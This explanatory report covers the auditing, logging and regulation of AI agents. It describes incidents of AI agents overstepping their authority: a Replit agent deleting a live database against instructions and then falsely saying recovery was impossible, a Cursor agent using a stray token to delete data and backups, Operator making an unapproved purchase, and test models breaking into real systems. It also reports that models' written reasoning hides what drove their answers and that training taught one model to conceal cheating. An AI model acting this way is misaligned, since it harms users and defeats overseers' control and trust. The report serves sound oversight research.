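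Timing also lowers the measured rate. If the number of changes grows by 10% a month and reversions come a month later, a true rate of 2.2% appears as 2.0%. The study also counts reversions without tracing each one to the change it undid, so it cannot show whether developers reverted AI-written changes more often than human ones. The measure does not cover outages or code that will be hard to maintain in two years, and He and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such problems.

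### Incidents without a count of exposure

Pan and colleagues say that software agents lack a public collection of failures that also lists how much the agents were used, in which version and with which tools. Until one exists, they would use incident reports to classify the causes of failures, not to estimate how often they occur. Public reports are also a biased sample, because a serious failure such as a deleted database is more likely to make the news than a slightly wrong refund.

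A detailed account of a single incident can still show how a failure happened and what would have stopped it.

#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and posted about the project as he went. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When he asked about recovery, the agent told him that the deletion could not be reversed, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

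The agent broke an explicit instruction, so its main failure was exceeding its authority. The incident was also a failure of auditability, because Lemkin had to rely on the agent's own account of what had happened, which was wrong on the most important point. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model produces such an explanation afterwards in response to a question, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

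Replit's agent could delete live data only because it was working directly on the live database. The chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. These measures do not depend on a better model, though a stronger one might have obeyed the instruction more often.

Lemkin's posts show what he asked for, what the agent did and what it told him, but cannot show whether it would have done the same on a second attempt. Nobody knows, therefore, whether its fault was occasional, like Agent B's, or would recur under the same conditions.

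#### PocketOS, April 2026

Nine months later, the company PocketOS lost its live database in a similar way. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent had been doing routine work in a test environment when its login details failed. The agent looked for another way in, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted the company's data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live data and its backups. Railway later recovered the data.

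The agent ran in the programming tool Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of its time. A much better model did not make deletions impossible, though two incidents are too few to tell whether they have become rarer per task. Capability may even have contributed to this deletion, since a weaker agent might have stopped at the failed login and asked for help.

The token was the more basic problem, because it allowed far more than the job required. Pan and colleagues cite Railway's account of the episode as an example of repairs such as replacing exposed credentials, narrowing permissions and making deletions reversible. Either narrower permissions or reversible deletions would have made the agent's wrong guess a minor problem.

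The investigators had the agent's transcript, which showed how it came to choose the deletion, and the host's records, which could confirm what it deleted and when. Either would have been less useful alone. For example, a host's log can show which token authorised a command, but not whether a person or an agent was using the token.

#### Operator, February 2025

Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had not asked it to buy anything, but it bought a dozen for $31.43, fees included, with the card stored in his grocery account. OpenAI had said Operator would ask before any purchase, and the company acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

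Unlike the two deletions, this failure can be compared with a test result. OpenAI had reported that Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases where it should have. The test covered other risky actions as well as purchases, so it does not give the rate for groceries. Still, anyone who read the result had reason to expect that Operator would sooner or later act without approval, although Fowler had no warning that it would do so in his case.

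A better model could raise the 92%. A check outside the model would be more reliable, but harder to build for a browser than for a refund tool, because ordinary software cannot easily tell which button on an unfamiliar website spends money. A simpler precaution is to give the agent an account with no stored card. The receipt showed what Operator had bought and at what price, but the record of the conversation was needed to establish that nobody had approved the purchase.

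#### Tests that reached real systems, 2026

In 2026, several AI companies and testing organisations disclosed that models had acted on real outside systems during security tests. In some of these tests, the instructions described the environment as simulated, but a setup mistake had left it connected to the internet. Pan and colleagues attribute such cases partly to the agent, which found a way out, carried on when it should have stopped and affected systems it had no authority to touch, and partly to the people in charge, who had not secured the test environment.

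The testers had defined the operating envelope as a closed simulation, but the real conditions lay outside it, so their expectations about what the model could harm were wrong even before it acted. In its own assessment in September 2026, Anthropic also faulted its models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

It is unclear whether stronger models would have done better, because they might recognise a real system sooner but are also more able to break into one. Pan and colleagues recommend controls that work in either case: blocking network access by default, listing the permitted targets and checking each target before the agent acts on it.

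Test runs usually leave fuller records than agents in ordinary use, and Anthropic could examine what its models had done. It reported finding no attempt at concealment in the cases it assessed. But the records alone did not alert anyone to the incidents. Pan and colleagues list delayed detection, exposed networks and excessive permissions among the incidents' features.

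## Logs, outside audits and legal requirements

To audit an agent, a reviewer needs a record with the right contents, some assurance that nobody has edited it, and a reason to look at it. Anthropic had full transcripts of the security tests in which its models broke into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company still took about seven months to notice one of the four intrusions, and found it only after assembling transcripts to share with METR.

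### What a log has to hold

Under NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, each audit record for ordinary software should establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. That is usually enough for a payroll program, because an engineer who knows the input and the version can read the code to find out why it paid the wrong amount. Nobody can yet read a language model that way, so an agent's log also has to preserve what the model received at each step.

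| Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, harness, instructions and policy | Which system made the decision? |
| Full input to the model, including notes from earlier cases | What information did it have? |
| Each tool call, with exact values | What did it try to do? |
| Each tool's reply | What came back, and did the action succeed? |
| The permission used and who granted it | Was the action authorised? |
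| Approvals, with what the approver saw | Who else was responsible? |
| Times from a single clock | In what order did things happen? |

When an agent keeps notes between cases, operators need to log more than the transcript of each case. A wrong note from March could cause a wrong refund in June, and the June transcript alone would not explain it. Pan and colleagues want operators to record where each stored item came from, what authority it carries, whether operators can recover it and whether the agent may act on it.

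### One disputed refund

Suppose a customer buys a return ticket, flies out and cancels the flight home. The agent refunds $150 of the $200 fare for that flight, keeping a $50 cancellation fee. Five months later the customer complains that the airline had moved the flight by four hours before the cancellation, and that its policy waives the fee in such cases. The log reads:

| Time | Event | Contents |
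|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Run starts | Model version, harness 4.2, instructions 31, refund policy 12 |
| 10:02:12 | Customer's message | "I can't fly home on Friday. Can I have my money back?" |
| 10:02:16 | Identity check | Passed, using a code sent to the customer's phone |
| 10:02:19 | Booking lookup | Outward flight used; flight home $200; no schedule change |
| 10:02:24 | Policy lookup | $50 fee, waived if the airline moves a flight by over three hours |
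| 10:02:31 | Payment request | $150 to the original card |
| 10:02:31 | Permission check | Allowed; refunds under $500 need no approval |
| 10:02:33 | Payment reply | Confirmed |

The agent had applied the policy correctly to out-of-date information. The stored reply contains no schedule change, and the booking database's history shows that the four-hour change did not arrive until 10:40. The database now shows the change, so a reviewer who looked only at the current entry would conclude that the agent had ignored it.

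The airline still owes the customer $50, but it knows to fix the slow feed of schedule changes instead of rewriting the agent's instructions. It can also search for other refunds that went out before a change reached the database. If the log had kept the tool calls but not the replies, the airline would probably have blamed the model.

### Detecting changes to the log

The airline has money at stake in such disputes, so a log that its staff can edit is weak evidence. The usual protection is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces, for practical purposes, a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of entry n covers both that entry and the previous fingerprint:

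h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1)).

If someone changes "$150" to "$200" in the sixth entry, the sixth fingerprint no longer matches. Recalculating it breaks the seventh, and so on to the end of the log. An editor could recalculate them all, so the airline should deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside party every night. Anyone can then check the day's entries against the deposited fingerprint.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. To find one, the reviewer needs a second record from another source. If the bank lists 412 refunds for a day and the log holds 411, one refund bypassed the logging system. The harness should write the log, and the agent should have no way to edit it.

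### What replay can reproduce

A reviewer can feed the recorded model outputs and tool replies back through the same version of the harness. Because the harness is ordinary code, it should make the same decisions, such as allowing a $150 payment without approval. Calling the model again is less dependable, because server load can change its answer even at temperature zero and the provider may have withdrawn that version of the model. The reviewer also has to replace the live tools with recorded or simulated ones, or the replay could pay the customer again.

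Calling the model again is more useful as an experiment than as a reconstruction. The reviewer could put the schedule change into the booking and run the case 20 times. If the agent charges the fee in some of those runs, it has a second fault that the original run did not expose. If it pays $200 every time, a faster feed would probably have prevented the mistake, although the failure rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 successes. One correct rerun of a failed request proves very little, because Agent B would get it right nine times out of ten.

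### Why written reasoning is weaker evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can keep that text too, though some providers release only a summary. The text is not guaranteed to describe what produced the agent's decision, even though it looks like the best evidence of it. The harness records an action such as a payment as it happens, whereas the reasoning is more output from the model. Pan and colleagues contrast this reasoning with the rules of inference in older expert systems, which people could inspect directly.

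In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested how faithful such reasoning is. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the team checked whether the hint appeared in its reasoning. It did in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model.

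A model might not mention a hint because the hint seemed unimportant. William Walden tested this in January 2026 by asking models directly about unusual content in the prompt and allowing them to use hints. The models still denied relying on hints that had demonstrably affected their answers.

These tests used easy hints, which a model can follow without writing anything down. METR found in 2025 that written reasoning revealed much more when the hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing. OpenAI researchers found later that year that monitors that read a model's reasoning caught more misbehaviour than those that saw only its actions and answers. The reasoning is therefore well worth keeping to help find possible misbehaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that none occurred, because a model may leave important information out of an explanation that looks harmless.

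Training can make a model's reasoning text a less reliable record of its intentions. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, and the model learned to keep cheating without writing about it. An auditor who relies on reasoning text should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for what that text said.

For the disputed refund, the reviewer can test the agent's explanation. If the agent wrote that it had deducted $50 because of the fee clause, the reviewer can remove the clause and rerun the case several times. If the deduction disappears, the clause affected the agent's decision.

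### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An airline can reconstruct the refunds its own agent issued, but it has to trust much of what the model's developer reports. Outside auditors have begun to check some of those reports. In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed parts of two of them.

The February report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to support a strong conclusion. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. A company can be right about its system without having given enough evidence,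 and someone who reads only the auditor's overall verdict would miss that.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report's case about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. They were also unsure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

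The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the report rates it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the misalignment being absent, and METR found the evidence for that inadequate. Reassurance based on limited capability also weakens as models become more capable.

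#### The redacted assessment

In its next assessment, in November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

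Readers can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers go faster. The published benchmark analysis gives a speed-up factor of about 1.9, but Brinsa reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about task difficulty. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

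The access still revealed information missing from the public record. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

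The terms of access had also changed. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it made no redactions. For the November work, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing parts. That is an improvement because readers can at least tell when evidence has been withheld.

#### Is METR independent enough?

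SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to the company it checks, since some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also has only about 35 employees. It takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and Gyges traces some of its funding to investors in Anthropic. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

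METR's published criticisms are evidence that it does more than approve what it sees, but they don't resolve the objection about authority. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be cautious in its criticism, and readers cannot tell how cautious it was. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR gained much wider access in October. This should help METR find more, but it does not require Anthropic to act on the findings.

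### Keeping both the test and the model secret

Outside testing usually requires one side to trust the other, because the developer could train on the evaluator's questions if it receives them, and the evaluator could leak the model if the developer hands it over. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that tries to avoid both risks by running the test inside a cryptographically secured "box".

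OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the PySyft software handled the submission, approval and execution of tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the model with its own prompts.

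Systems of this kind generally work in the following way:

1. The evaluator submits a test program, and both sides approve it, including exactly which results it may release.
2. Isolated hardware loads the program and issues a signed statement of the code it is running.
3. Each side checks the statement, then releases the key to its own encrypted material: the model for the developer, the questions for the evaluator.
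4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results, such as a total score.

Keeping the questions secret would prevent a developer from preparing for them exactly. It would not have stopped agents from finding the GAIA answers on the web, as they did in the Princeton study, because those answers were already public. Secrecy also makes bad questions harder to find. Researchers found τ-bench's faulty airline tasks because they could read them. If the tasks had been secret, agents would have kept losing marks for correct refusals. A second evaluator could inspect secret questions in confidence, but that evaluator would also have to be trusted.

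The pilot also tested a small model's answers to prompts. An airline's agent includes a harness, tools and a policy as well as a model, so a score from such a test would cover only the model. The airline would still need proof that its provider was serving the model that was tested.

### Safety cases for self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars have more experience with this kind of scrutiny. Many write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. For the refund agent, one claim might be that nobody receives a refund without an identity check. The evidence could be the code that blocks such payments, the results of attempts to bypass it, and a monthly comparison of the log with the bank's records. The safety case would also have to list its assumptions, such as that the phone numbers on file are correct.

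UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover and calls for an independent assessment of it. The assessor checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. Because the standard does not set a maximum crash rate, a company could meet it with a safety target that others think too low.

Under European rules from 2022, the authority that approves fully automated vehicles audits the manufacturer's safety management and documents. The vehicle also has to pass tests on tracks and roads, and the manufacturer has to report safety problems once the vehicle is in use. This combination is closer to what an AI agent would need than a review of documents alone.

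A detailed record helps investigators only if they see all of it. In October 2023, another car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Engineers could later tell from the robotaxi's data that it had tried to pull over because its software mistook the collision for a side impact. But Cruise's first report to federal regulators left out the dragging, and the company later admitted to filing a false report.

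Pan and colleagues propose a "reliability case" for AI systems, based on the same approach. It would list the operating envelope, the measurements and the changes that would invalidate the evidence. Agents probably need that list of changes more than cars do, because a developer can change an agent's behaviour by editing a sentence.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI used as a safety component in products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but an airline's refund agent probably is not.

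Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and substantial changes and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it does not specify whether prompts, tool replies or model versions must be kept. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using their systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The customer with the disputed $50 complained after five months. If the rules had applied to the airline, it could have deleted the evidence a month or two later and still met that minimum.

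Article 15 requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. It sets no numerical minimum and does not mention repeated runs. A provider has to declare how accurate the system is and how that was measured, but the providers of Agents A and B could both declare 90%. Article 13 may be more useful because it requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. Once Agent A's provider knew that partly used tickets affected the agent's accuracy, it would have to say so in the instructions.

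Articles 12 and 15 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but amendments passed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU delayed them largely because the technical standards were not ready. European standards bodies have been drafting one standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, and another on accuracy and robustness. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging.

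These standards matter because the articles are so general. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own compliance without an outside auditor, so each provider will decide for itself how to interpret anything the standards leave vague.

### Standards work in the United States

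The United States has no general federal law equivalent to Articles 12 and 15, and most of the work there concerns voluntary standards. In early 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for evidence on the security of AI agents and launched an initiative on agent standards. Another part of NIST proposed a project on identifying agents, authorising them and tracing their actions, which is the most relevant of these efforts to logging.

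Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), sent in March by Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues, argues that an unreliable agent is a security threat even when nobody attacks it. If a refund agent enforces its policy in only three of five attempts, a customer can get around it by asking again. When several agents work together, the others can accept one agent's wrong output as a premise, and the resulting failures are hard to trace to their source.

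The submission recommends that NIST standardise the Princeton team's testing method and check benchmarks for errors. It also recommends guidance for particular settings, similar to the Safety Integrity Levels in industrial control, which require more rigour where a failure would have worse consequences. Under the proposal, organisations would also share incident reports, as pilots do.

The submission's evidence is more mixed than its claims suggest. One heading states that the threats have not diminished as models became more capable, but a later passage reports that calibration and safety have improved. The proposal for incident reports also depends on logs, which the submission hardly discusses. Each report would classify a failure, for example as a problem of consistency. To classify a wrong refund this way, an investigator needs the original inputs and enough reruns to know whether the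 agent usually gets that request right.

### What records and audits cost

A refund log can contain names, card details and details of a death in the customer's family. EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, which conflicts with keeping everything in case of a dispute. One partial solution is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and build the hash chain from the encrypted text. Deleting the key then makes the data unreadable but leaves the chain intact. The airline still has to decide when to delete each key, because afterwards it can no longer use the log to settle a complaint from that customer.

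Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the most informative evidence may also be the most valuable to competitors. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Where the stakes are modest, a reasonable compromise is to let an evaluator see everything and disclose which conclusions depend on secret evidence. This is less satisfactory for claims about catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get any assessment, but endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full version.

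Reading logs takes much more work than storing them. Anthropic's first search for intrusions covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts with a simple filter, which flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Human review at five minutes each would have taken about 400 working years. The search found no further incidents of similar severity, but a model that reviews the work of closely related models may share their blind spots.

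Spot checks by people would help measure what the filter misses, but they would not rule out rare events. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and found no intrusions, up to about 0.1% of the rest, or about 470,000 transcripts, could still contain one.

Audits can also become reviews of paperwork. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's own report, and for the November assessment METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 directly, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Reviewers could not have learned that figure from a description of the model's safeguards. Direct testing also has a drawback, since outsiders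 bore some of the consequences of this test.

An auditor at the airline could read the refund procedure and confirm that it requires an identity check. For a stronger audit, the auditor would draw 300 payments from the bank's list, look in the log for an identity check before each payment, and then have test customers ask for refunds on other people's bookings.
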